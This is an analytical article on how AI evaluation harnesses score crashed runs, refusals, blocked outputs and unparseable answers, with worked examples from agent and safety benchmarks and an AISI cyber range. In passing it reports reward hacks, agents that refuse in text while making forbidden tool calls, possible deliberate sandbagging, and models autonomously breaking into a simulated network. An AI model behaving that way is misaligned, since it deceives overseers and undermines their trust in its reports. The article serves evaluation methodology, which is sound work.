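|---|---|---|
| 3 | A failure can change the headline number that a paper would cite | 11 |
| 2 | It mishandles failures in a way that a reader cannot detect from the published results | 31 |
| 1 | It logs failures somewhere but does not count them by type beside the score | 9 |
| 0 | It shows all failures beside the score | 0 |

The entries add up to 51 because OpenAI's simple-evals repository appears twice. Its code for the SimpleQA benchmark scored 3 and the rest of its code scored 1. None of the 50 repositories reports, next to the headline score, how many runs failed, hit an error or were skipped.

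No repository scored 0, even without the 15 training frameworks, which could inflate the totals because their users care more about the trained model than about a benchmark score. All 15 scored 2 or 3, and excluding them leaves a split of 8, 19 and 9.

The audit shows what the code does when a run fails, but not how often runs fail. A harness with a severity of 3 may still give an accurate score when nothing crashes. The seven coding patterns the team looked for also include faults unrelated to crashes, such as judge verdicts the software cannot read.

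The same caution applies to the 37 discrepancies that Masters and colleagues list alongside the audit, in which different reporting rules lead to different figures. Of these, 22 concern task success, 9 cost or token counts, and 6 timing. Only 5 of the 37 compare two treatments of exactly the same output. The largest gap in task success, 24.6 percentage points, comes from prompt wording rather than missing runs.

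### What the code does with a crash

Most harnesses run tasks in a loop and catch errors so that one crash does not stop the rest. The score then depends on what the harness adds to its list of results after catching an error, which a single line of code can determine. Adding a zero counts the crash as a failure, while adding nothing means the average covers only the runs that did not crash.

WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites, records no score for a run that hits an error. It logs the error, moves on to the next task, and averages only the recorded scores. AgentBench also computes accuracy only over results with no recorded error. AgentBoard writes timeouts to an error file and does not include them in the scores.

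WebArena can also count an infrastructure fault as the agent's mistake instead of dropping it. If an action fails because the infrastructure has broken, the code that controls the browser can report that the episode is still going. The agent may then carry on in the broken environment and end with an ordinary failure.

Other repositories score errors as zero. Aider, a coding assistant with its own benchmark, stores each crashed run as a row with an error message and divides by the number of rows, so the crash lowers the score. Promptfoo, a general testing tool, gives a zero when the provider returns an error and does not distinguish it from a wrong answer. Lighteval records an empty response if a provider's content filter blocks the output or if repeated requests fail, and then marks it wrong. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the filter would be most likely to block the most dangerous responses,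 so the model would lose points for the answers the test is meant to detect.

Masters and colleagues describe the 31 entries with a severity of 2 as dropping failures with no visible counter. That description fits AgentBench but not aider, promptfoo or lighteval, also in this group, which keep at least some failures as zeros. Dropping failures raises a success rate if the lost runs would mostly have failed, while recording them as zeros can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged. Correcting a score therefore requires knowing which rule the harness applied.

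Agent-R1, a training framework, treats runs that reach the length limit as complete. In the computer-use test OSWorld, a general error handler writes "Time limit exceeded" whatever the actual error was, so this label can't reliably separate timeouts from other crashes. OSWorld also gives a zero when the file it needs to check does not exist. That is reasonable if the agent never created the file, but not if a fault in the virtual machine deleted it.

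Masters and colleagues read the code of four harnesses that handle SWE-bench tasks to compare how each treats a container that times out in the middle of the tests. They did not run the harnesses side by side. The official harness counts the task as a failure, verifiers may retry and recover it, and SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent remove it from the submission. Suppose one of 100 tasks times out and an agent solves 40 of the other 99. Its score would be 40.0% on the official harness, up to 41.0% with verifiers, and 40.4% with the other two. With 20 timeouts and 40 of the other 80 tasks solved, the scores would be 40%, up to 60%, and 50%.

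Errors counted as zeros can also affect how a model learns. Verifiers, which is mainly used for training, gives a run a reward of zero if the scoring function raises an error, then compares each run's reward with its group's average. Suppose two of four runs earn 1, one earns 0, and scoring the fourth causes an error. The average is 0.50 with the extra zero and 0.67 without it. The error therefore changes how strongly training reinforces or discourages the behaviour in the other three runs.

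Inspect AI, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, came closest to good practice in the audit. In the April 2026 version, the "fail_on_error" setting is on by default, so an error in one sample makes the evaluation fail visibly. Users can switch the setting off, which Masters and colleagues say is common. With it off, the evaluation continues past errors, and the accuracy figure appears without a count of errors by type.

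People have good reason to switch off the strict setting, which fails the whole evaluation if any run has an error. If each of 1,000 runs has a 0.5% chance of an error, the chance that all of them finish is less than 1%. Almost every evaluation of that size would fail at least once, possibly after days of expensive work. The strict setting prevents a misleading score, but a long agent evaluation also needs a way to continue after an error and still show how many runs it lost.

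### Reruns and unreliable infrastructure

Many evaluators repeat broken runs instead of dropping them or counting them as zeros. To measure time horizons, METR now starts six independent runs of each task, with limits on tokens and time. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. The whole process, including setup and review, typically takes at least one to two weeks.

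Before the main test, METR tries each model on a smaller set of development tasks and adjusts the scaffold to remove spurious failures. For models with public weights, it also has to find a provider that runs the model correctly and reliably. This preparation helps because technical faults may affect one model more than another. For example, a new model on an unfamiliar service may crash more often than an older one that the team has tested for months.

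After the runs finish, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, which can reveal failures caused by too tight a limit. It also looks for "reward hacks", false successes in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores.

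Rerunning does not remove all the bias from crashes. Let p be the chance that an attempt solves a task and c the chance that it crashes. If the testers rerun every crash until the task finishes, the chance of a recorded success is

p + cp + c²p + … = p / (1 − c)

If an agent has a 40% chance of success and a 20% chance of crashing on every attempt, and testers rerun each crashed attempt until one finishes, its average score will be 0.4 / 0.8 = 50%, the same as if they dropped the crashes. A rerun gives the agent another try after a crash but not after an ordinary failure, and the agent doesn't deserve that extra try if it caused the crash. If the crash came from an unsafe act, the rerun also replaces the evidence of that act with a new attempt in which the agent may behave well.

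Rerunning does help when crashes depend on the task but not on what the agent did. In the earlier example, where network faults destroyed 200 long runs, repeating those runs would restore the balance between short and long tasks and bring the expected unsafe rate back to 6.0%.

Infrastructure can change scores even when nothing crashes, by using up the agent's time. Masters and colleagues report, for example, that recorded times for the same SWE-bench task are systematically longer on Modal, a cloud service, than with Docker, a program for running containers. They also report that two scripts for OSWorld differ by at least 30 seconds because of a fixed pause, plus 5 to 15 seconds for starting a virtual machine. If a ten-minute limit included 45 seconds of such delays, the agent would lose 7.5% of its working time, and some slow runs that would otherwise have succeeded would time out.

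Inspect AI records working time and waiting time separately, which makes it easier to tell whether an agent was slow or was waiting for a server. Without that distinction, a capable agent can appear to have run out of time when it was waiting for a busy provider.

Unreliable infrastructure distorts some scores much more than others. In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, 6% of samples failed, but this probably caused little bias because most seem to have failed before the model produced anything. The same failure rate could cause much more bias if the failures were long runs that broke after two days of work.

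### The runs behind AISI's "every completed run"

In December 2026 AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reports results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range to date. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or AI systems can practise attacks. Zero Energy simulates a company network that has been through a security review and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards switched off.

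AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in "every completed run". A third, older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The Astra models' perfect record counts only completed runs, so their success rate over all runs depends on how many did not finish.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 finished runs for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated infrastructure problem halted GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026).

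If the problem had nothing to do with the model, it is correct to leave out the run and report 11 out of 11. Counting the run as a failure gives 11 out of 12, or 91.7%. This difference of 8.3 percentage points is smaller than the uncertainty from having so few runs. Even with 11 successes in 11 runs, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to about 72%. The main finding, that the model can usually break into this network without human help, holds either way.

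GPT-6 Astra, the model that lost a run, also had the longer runs. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. If faults were equally likely in every hour, and the medians are a fair guide to total running time, a single fault would have about a 73% chance of hitting GPT-6 Astra. The loss is therefore what we would expect from ordinary faults, but one lost run is far too little evidence to show that run length caused it.

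In a cyber range, "infrastructure problem" needs some explanation, because the agent's task is to attack the infrastructure. An attack that crashes a virtual machine could look like a technical fault. The range also had known technical difficulties. Zorz reports that AISI turned off a Windows security feature because it worked poorly with virtual machines running inside other virtual machines, and that a router configuration error gave the models more access than AISI had intended. There is no sign that GPT-6 Astra caused its own run to fail, but ruling that out would require knowing which component failed and what the agent was doing at the time.

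The router error matters more than the missing run because it may have made the range easier in every run, and completing all 12 runs would not have corrected it. The error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside of the network.

### When a zero makes a model look safer

Counting crashed runs as failures is the cautious choice on an ordinary benchmark, because it prevents a developer from raising its score by discarding its worst runs. In a test of dangerous capability, the same rule can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model can break into a network in 60% of attempts, and unreliable servers end a fifth of the runs regardless of what the model is doing. If the lost runs count as failures, the model scores 48%, and a developer that has promised stronger safeguards at 50% would conclude that it did not need them.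 Excluding the lost runs gives the correct score of 60%.

The rule also creates a bad incentive, because a less reliable harness would make the same model look even safer. It is therefore better to rerun runs that clearly failed for outside reasons, or leave them out of a capability score, and to report how many there were. Crashes with an unknown cause are harder to handle. A safety team can calculate the score both ways and check whether the higher figure would change its decision.

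When a model rarely succeeds, testers may learn little from its success rate, whether they drop crashed runs or count them as failures. Suppose it finishes three of four runs without breaking in, and the fourth crashes after it has taken over most of the network. Its success rate is 0% under either rule, even though the fourth run may have been close to a first success. A score for partial progress would record some of what the model achieved in that run. On The Last Ones, an earlier range with a 32-step attack, AISI plots the average number of steps each model completes against the tokens it has used, up to 100 million tokens per run. An agent that reaches the token limit after completing 20 steps gets credit for those 20 steps.

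Token limits have a large effect on results of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, according to Zorz. A limit of 73 million would have stopped about half of its runs before they succeeded, and a harness that counts stopped runs as failures would have reported a success rate of around 50% instead of 100%. That would be a fair estimate of what the model can do within 73 million tokens, but it would understate what the model can do with more.

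Even crashes that the agent causes may offer little protection, because an attacker can run the agent again. If an agent succeeds in 40% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so many attackers could afford several attempts. On a real network, a crash might alert the owners and end the attack, but Zero Energy had no human defenders to respond.

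## Refusals in tests of dangerous capability and harmful behaviour

A refusal is a complete answer that the harness can record normally, whereas a crashed run usually ends without an answer. How evaluators should score a refusal depends on what they are testing.

Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model could do for someone who had its full help. A refusal hides this, because a model that declines to write an attack program might be able to write an excellent one or none at all. Tests of harmful behaviour measure how often a model does harm when asked to, so a refusal is part of what they measure and is usually a good result.

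Models also decline for reasons unrelated to safety. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish safety refusal, where answering would be unsafe, from epistemic abstention, where the model has no reliable basis for an answer. In a capability test, an honest "I don't know" is evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, so it should count as a failure. A safety refusal doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge, but it can look very similar to an abstention in a transcript.

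### Four ways to score a refusal

| Treatment | In a test of capability | In a test of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Count as a failure | Can make the model look less capable than it is | Penalises a safe response if "success" means behaving safely |
| Count as safe | Mistakes unwillingness for inability | Correct, if the model also took no harmful action |
| Drop | Assumes the model would do as well on the refused tasks as on the others | Removes safe responses, so the model looks more dangerous |
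| Rerun | Works if refusals are rare and the model does not refuse the same task every time | Replaces a safe response with another chance to do harm |

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 dangerous tasks and solves 30 of the other 40. It has solved 75% of the tasks it attempted and 30% of all the tasks. Its ability without refusals could be anywhere from 30%, if it would have failed all 60 refused tasks, to 90%, if it would have solved them all. The 75% score matches that ability only if the model would have solved 45 of the 60.

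If a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can solve half the tasks, the two scores lead to opposite decisions, and these results can't show which is correct. A test of behaviour doesn't have this ambiguity, because someone who makes each request once gets harmful help 30% of the time.

Rerunning refused tasks can work well when refusals are rare. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on the stages of a penetration test, an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses. They counted a response as a refusal only if the model clearly did not attempt the task. They reran the task with the same input and left the refusal out of the capability score. This happened in 6 of 648 runs (0.93%), too few to affect the overall results much, and all 6 were in the two stages where models write or correct attack code.

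Rerunning refusals could matter more for a single model's score. Three of the six refusals came from Claude 3.7 in the stage where models write attack code. Each model attempted 12 scenarios three times, so Claude refused in 3 of 36 runs, or 8%. Only 11% of its attack programs worked, tying it with GPT-3.5 Turbo for the lowest score. If all runs count equally and all three reruns succeeded, scoring the refusals as failures would have cut Claude's success rate to about 3%.

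Yang and colleagues infer from the low refusal rate that the other failures were genuine attempts that went wrong. That is probably true of most of them, but a model can also write a deliberately weak program without disclosing it, and their rule would count that program as an attempt. Claude's responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than most of the other models were allowed, which may have cut off some of its longer programs.

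Rerunning would not help with the model that refused 60 tasks if it refused the same 60 every time. If its refusals varied from run to run, reruns would eventually produce an attempt at every task. But the resulting score would reflect how the model performs when a user keeps asking, so evaluators should report the original refusal rate beside it.

### Reporting harm with and without refusals

Evaluators can publish more than one score instead of choosing a single way to treat refusals. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents that receive openly malicious requests. The benchmark has 110 basic tasks, or 440 with variations, in areas such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. One task is to find someone who makes fake passports and order one by email. The agent uses simulated tools, and its harm score depends on how much of the task it completes. A separate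 LLM judge checks for refusals.

The table shows results for requests with no attempt to get around the model's safeguards. The last column divides each harm score by the share of tasks the model did not refuse.

| Model | Tasks refused | Harm score, all tasks | Highest possible harm score, refused tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 62.5% | 80% |
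| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 91% |

Across all tasks, Mistral Large 2's harm score is six times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Dropping refused tasks could make the two look about equally harmful, or make Claude look worse. The figures in the last column are upper limits because a refused task can still earn part of the harm score. Gemini's row leaves out about 16% of the tasks because a technical error affected tools that need no input.

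Agents sometimes refuse only after using several tools, so a refused task can still earn points, and the judge reads every message in the run. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, says a task is marked as refused if a refusal appears at any point. Dropping refused tasks would therefore also discard any harm the agent did before it stopped.

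Andriushchenko and colleagues use the score without refusals more narrowly, to check whether a model that no longer refuses is still competent. For comparison, they wrote a harmless version of every task. The harmless version of the passport task is to email a consulate about a lost passport. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82% on the harmless tasks it did not refuse. In a separate test where the team overcame most of the model's refusals, it scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse.

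In this benchmark, the harmless tasks were a good guide to Claude's ability on the harmful ones because the hard part of both is using several tools in the right order. The method would work less well where the dangerous part is specialist knowledge. For example, a harmless question about viruses may not test whether a model knows how to make a virus more dangerous.

Even within one benchmark, the right way to score a refusal can differ between tasks. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) tests whether agents misuse information remembered from earlier sessions, with 24 scripted episodes for each of five risks. By default, an agent that refuses to act fails the episode. That makes sense when the task is to use a customer's new address instead of the old one. But refusing is the safe response for two of the risks, which are revealing one user's information to another and breaking an earlier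 instruction such as "do not send". Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated a second score that counts these refusals as passes.

Under the default scoring, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, passed 1 of the 24 episodes on leaking information. Its 23 failures could include both leaks and refusals, so its pass rate under the second scoring could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. Jiang and colleagues published the second set of rates with their data rather than in the paper, so readers of the paper alone can't tell how many of the failures were refusals.

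### Accuracy on attempted questions

SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge, shows how dropping unanswered questions can reverse a ranking. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) grade each response to the test's 4,326 short questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct among attempted |
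|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |

GPT-4o gives more right answers than Claude, leading by 9.3 points over all questions. But Claude's answers are more likely to be right, and it leads by 6.5 points over attempted questions. (GPT-4o's 38.0% on attempted questions appears to be a small error, since 38.2 out of 99.0 is 38.6%.)

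Used alone, accuracy on attempted questions rewards a model for abstaining, just as a score over submitted patches rewards a coding system for submitting only easy fixes. Wei and colleagues therefore combine the two measures in an F-score, their harmonic mean. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted, this simplifies to

F = 2c / (1 + a)

The F-score has the opposite flaw, because it rewards guessing. An extra guess raises F whenever its chance of being right is more than F/2. GPT-4o's F-score is 38.4%, so it would gain from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right.

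Wei and colleagues also suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for a wrong answer, where the evaluator sets p by deciding how bad a wrong answer is. With these results, the two models tie when 38.2 − 60.8p = 28.9 − 36.1p, which gives p of about 0.38. GPT-4o scores higher if p is below that, and Claude scores higher if p is above it.

None of these scores reliably measures dangerous knowledge, because "not attempted" can mean either that the model does not know the answer or that it is unwilling to give it. The SimpleQA grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) uses that label when a model says it does not know, refuses to answer, or is too vague. Ignorance probably explains most of these responses to trivia questions, but many responses to questions about nerve agents could be safety refusals, and the grader would need a separate label for them.

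### Models that refuse different tasks

Even when two models refuse equally often, dropping refusals can leave them scored on different tasks. Suppose models G and H can each solve 80% of 50 easy tasks and 20% of 50 hard ones, or 50% overall. G refuses 40 of the hard tasks and H refuses 40 of the easy ones, regardless of whether they could solve them.

G attempts 50 easy tasks and 10 hard ones and solves 42 of the 60, or 70%. H attempts 10 easy tasks and 50 hard ones and solves 18 of the 60, or 30%. The 40-point gap comes entirely from which tasks each model refused. In a real test, the most dangerous requests may also be the hardest, so a model that refuses only those requests would look more capable than an equally able model that refuses at random.

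Comparing G and H only on the 20 tasks that both attempted would give each a score of about 50%. This removes the unfair difference between their task sets, but when many models are compared, there may be few shared tasks left. Those may also be the least dangerous tasks, because no model refused them.

The GAP benchmark shows how much a comparison of models can change when it leaves out runs with no tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models as workplace agents in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Most requests were for data the agent should not access. Under neutral instructions, the share of runs with no forbidden tool call ranged from 21% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among runs with at least one tool call, the range was only 11% to 24%.

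Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools, since it used none in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. They are right that Claude was not much better at avoiding forbidden calls once it started using tools. But when someone asks for forbidden data, using no tools is often the correct response. For a company choosing an agent, the rates over all runs are more relevant. Claude made forbidden calls in 20% of all runs and DeepSeek in 79%.

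Claude's avoidance of tools would be less reassuring if Claude also avoided them on permitted requests. The benchmark includes such requests, so comparing how often each model uses tools on them would help distinguish refusal from general inactivity.

Rates calculated only from the actions a model took can also come from very few cases. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which tests when agents decide to use tools, reports a harm rate of 100% among the calls Mistral-7B made in response to harmful requests. That rate is based on only 23 calls and has a 95% confidence interval of 85.7% to 100%.

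### Agents that refuse in words and act anyway

An agent's written refusal does not prove that it did nothing harmful. In one GAP run, the model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while requesting patient records and exporting a document. A grader who read only the reply would have marked the run as safe.

Masters and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark's public data to find out how often this happens. Of 4,855 responses whose text the benchmark had scored as safe, 1,002 (20.6%) came with forbidden tool calls. In 997 of these, the model visibly refused the request. An evaluator who dropped refusals would therefore discard nearly all of these unsafe runs along with the safe ones.

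By a rough estimate from the published rates, about 7,450 of the 13,533 runs with requests for forbidden data, or 55%, included forbidden calls. Counting all 4,855 responses with safe text as safe runs would lower the rate to about 48%. Dropping them would raise it to about 74%, because most of them were in fact safe. These figures assume that nearly all of these responses came from requests for forbidden data.

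The error is much larger for some models. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made forbidden calls in 84% of runs, and 211 of its 266 text refusals came with a forbidden call. Counting those 211 refusals as safe would cut its measured rate of forbidden calls to 56%. Under the same instructions, only 7.2% of Claude's text refusals came with a forbidden call.

A model may make a forbidden call to look up data, realise what the data is, and then decline to pass it on, so a refusal after a forbidden call does not always mean that the model said one thing and intended another. In a third of the runs, a monitoring system blocked forbidden calls and told the model so, and some of the "refusals" in those runs may only be reports that the model had no access. The attempted call still matters, because on a real system without such a block, a call that sends or deletes data could do damage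 before the model replies.

### Blocked and rerouted requests

A developer can also put safeguards outside the model, such as a separate program that checks requests and blocks the dangerous ones. The evaluator may then receive a standard refusal, an error or an empty response, and can't always tell whether the model itself declined.

A safeguard can also send risky requests to a different model. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Rerouting is harder to notice than blocking because nothing appears to be missing. Suppose a strong model can solve 80% of a set of dangerous tasks and a weaker one 20%. If the safeguard reroutes 70% of the requests at random, the measured score is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%. That is a fair estimate of what an ordinary user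 can get, but it greatly understates what the strong model can do. To measure the strong model's ability separately, the evaluator needs a record of which model wrote each answer.

Even a missing output can be hard to explain. Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on questions about language and literature for *The LALA Benchmark*. In a run with 2,131 reworded prompts, Claude Fable 5 failed to produce an answer 47 times, including on every version of three questions. The team classed these as generation failures and scored them zero. Safeguards may have blocked some of them, but nothing published about the run shows this. In the main run, Fable left six questions blank after three attempts each, and the records do not fully explain those either.

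The 47 failures had little effect on the ranking. They were 2.2% of Fable's outputs, so perfect answers to all of them would have raised its score of 62.0% by only about 2 points. Fable was already 6 points ahead of the next model.

Whether Ministral Reasoning, another model in the same test, outscored its sister model, Ministral Instruct, depended on how missing outputs were treated. Ministral Reasoning failed to produce a readable answer to 35.5% of the reworded prompts. With those failures scored as zero, it got 19.3% and Instruct got 27.9%. With them left out, it led 29.8% to 28.3% on the 199 questions it had answered at least once. That lead may be misleading, because Ministral Reasoning left nothing blank in the main run and human graders still put Instruct ahead, 34.9% to 29.7%. The main run is an imperfect check, since its graders and answers were different.

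### Testing with safeguards removed

The most direct way to learn what a model could do without refusing is to test a version that doesn't refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test each model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards estimates how much harm is possible if somebody gets past them or steals the model, while testing with safeguards shows how well they work.

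Two models that refuse equally often can pose very different risks if their safeguards fail. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of this work by the research group FAR.AI, gives results for four models. The team had no versions of the models without safeguards, so it estimated what the models knew by asking weapons-related chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. It then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and measured how often the models complied.

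| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro comply at similar rates, but o1 is much more accurate on the relevant chemistry, so a failure of its safeguards would probably matter more. FAR.AI describes the exercise as a demonstration rather than a formal safety evaluation. Answering test questions is much easier than making a weapon, so the accuracy figures are only a rough guide to the danger.

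Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without safeguards to test. Bowen and colleagues say that the developer then has to make a "helpful-only" version for the test. The extra training could change the model's abilities as well as how often it refuses, so the developer should check that both versions score about the same on harmless tasks.

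Some model versions described as having no safeguards still refuse. Bowen and colleagues found persistent refusals in Meta's tests of models "without guardrails". Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not say how often they refused. The refusal rate is essential for interpreting such a test. In the example of 100 dangerous tasks, suppose a low-refusal version refuses 5 and solves 70 of the other 95. Its ability is then between 70% and 75%, compared with 30% to 90% for the original model.

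Even with refusals removed, a test may miss some of what a model can do. Better instructions or tools might still raise the model's score, so a low score is weaker evidence that it is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. A version of the model that never refuses is also an attractive target for theft, so a developer that keeps one needs to protect it accordingly.

Outside evaluators have often had to work without access to models that have their safeguards removed. Bowen and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2025 and found that independent groups mostly tested models with safeguards in place. They suggested that limited access might be the reason. Access has improved in at least some cases. For example, AISI tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off.

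## Answers and judge verdicts that cannot be parsed

A model can answer a question and still get no usable score if the harness can't find the answer in the response. This can also happen when an LLM judge grades a response but the harness can't read the grade. Harnesses handle these failures differently. In two recent safety studies, the failures were concentrated on the most harmful material.

### How a harness finds an answer

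Many test prompts include instructions for formatting the answer, such as writing "My answer is" followed by a letter. The harness then searches the response with a regular expression, a pattern of characters to match. The search fails if the model writes "I would go with the second option", reaches its token limit before giving an answer, or declines to choose. It can also return the wrong letter. For example, a pattern that matches the first capital letter standing alone would extract A from "A hard choice, but B".

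When the harness cannot parse an answer or verdict, it may drop the item or score it as wrong, with the same effects as for crashed runs. It may also fill in a default value, and the effect depends on which value it uses.

Some harnesses avoid searching the output for an answer by choosing the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. This always produces an answer, but the answer may mean little. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) introduce a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts in English and ten African languages in *AFRIGUARD*. They trained one small model to begin its output with a special tag, then tested it by comparing the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as its next word. The model still tended to begin with the tag, so the test compared two words it was unlikely to write at that point. No results were missing, but the score may have understated what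 the model had learned.

Extraction errors can be very large. While preparing *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of six models, Gringras (2026) found that a faulty regular expression had created a false gap of 48 percentage points on a test of factual recall. Gringras caught the error by reading the raw responses beside their scores. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the study, says the faulty scores looked normal enough that the error would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The post also describes a joint exercise in late 2024 in which the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore got different results from the same mathematics test on the same model. They traced the discrepancy to output parsing and token limits.

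### Missing choices in ManagerBench

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models put people's safety before a business goal. Each scenario makes the model a manager and gives it two options. In one scenario, the model can speed up a harvest by shrinking the safety zones around farm workers, which would cause some minor injuries, or keep the zones and lose part of the crop.

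The benchmark has 1,428 scenarios of this kind and 1,012 control scenarios in which the business option damages only cheap objects such as furniture. A model's harm avoidance is the share of the first set in which it picks the safe option. Its control pragmatism is the share of the second set in which it picks the business option. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two.

The harness looks for a letter after "My answer is". A response with no clear choice counts as incorrect in both sets. Simhi and colleagues argue that inaction is a failure because a safe option was always available.

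This rule hardly matters for most of the models, which gave no valid choice in 0.20% to 4.67% of cases. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid choice in 44.51% of cases when it was limited to 128 tokens of reasoning, compared with 0.20% without the limit.

The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts. The limited Gemini gave no valid choice in 1,086 of the 2,440 scenarios. It chose correctly in 490 scenarios in each of the two sets, so its other 374 valid choices were wrong. Simhi and colleagues do not say how the missing choices divide between the sets, so the table's figures depend on the assumption that the same share is missing from each.

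| Treatment of the 1,086 missing choices | Harm avoidance | Control pragmatism | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong (published) | 34.3% | 48.4% | 40.2% |
| Dropped | 61.8% | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Counted as right | 78.8% | 92.9% | 85.3% |

Dropping the missing choices would give the limited Gemini a score of 72.4%, moving it from fifth place to first among the eight configurations, ahead of the unlimited Gemini at 67.4%. This score does not depend on how the missing choices divide between the two sets, because the model was right 490 times in each and the harmonic mean therefore simplifies to 980/1,354.

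The model gave only 374 wrong answers in total, so it chose the harmful option in at most 26.2% of the 1,428 scenarios. Its published harm avoidance score of 34.3% is also easy to misread as meaning that it chose to harm people in the other 65.7%, but that 65.7% includes the scenarios in which it chose nothing.

Counting a missing choice as wrong makes sense for measuring whether the model would be a good manager, since a manager who never decides is little use, but it is misleading for measuring how willing the model is to cause harm. Simhi and colleagues advise caution with this configuration's results and think the limit on reasoning probably caused the missing choices. They found no explicit refusals when they searched its responses for phrases such as "cannot choose", although a search for exact phrases will miss refusals worded differently.

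The model may have run out of tokens before giving its answer. Most models in the study could write at most 1,024 tokens, and a model with little room to reason beforehand may reason in the response instead. One published response from the limited Gemini discusses both options at length and gives its choice only in the last line, while one from the unlimited Gemini opens with its choice. If many responses were cut off before they gave a choice, the right fix would be to raise the limit and rerun them.

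### Bias scores and answer format

A test's answer format can change its score even when every answer is readable. Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The harness extracted a letter from the multiple-choice answers, and an LLM judge graded the open-ended ones.

| Test | What it measures | Open-ended score minus multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|
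| BBQ | Social bias | +4.8 points |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | +5.7 points |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to agreeing with the user's opinion | +19.6 points |
| AI factual recall | Facts about AI models | −1.0 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| MMLU | General knowledge | −9.2 points |

Gringras summarises the effect as about 5 to 20 points. The bias test, BBQ, is at the bottom of that range, with scores of 94.3% in multiple-choice form and 99.2% in open-ended form. The earlier post reported a much larger gap, from 83.0% to 99.2%. The open-ended score is the same in both accounts, so only the multiple-choice score, which depends on answer extraction, changed.

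These gaps could come from the models, the scoring or failed extraction. A model may answer differently when it isn't given options to choose from. An LLM judge may also accept a vague answer that would get no credit as a multiple-choice response. Gringras attributes the gaps to the measurement as a whole rather than to any change in the models' underlying safety.

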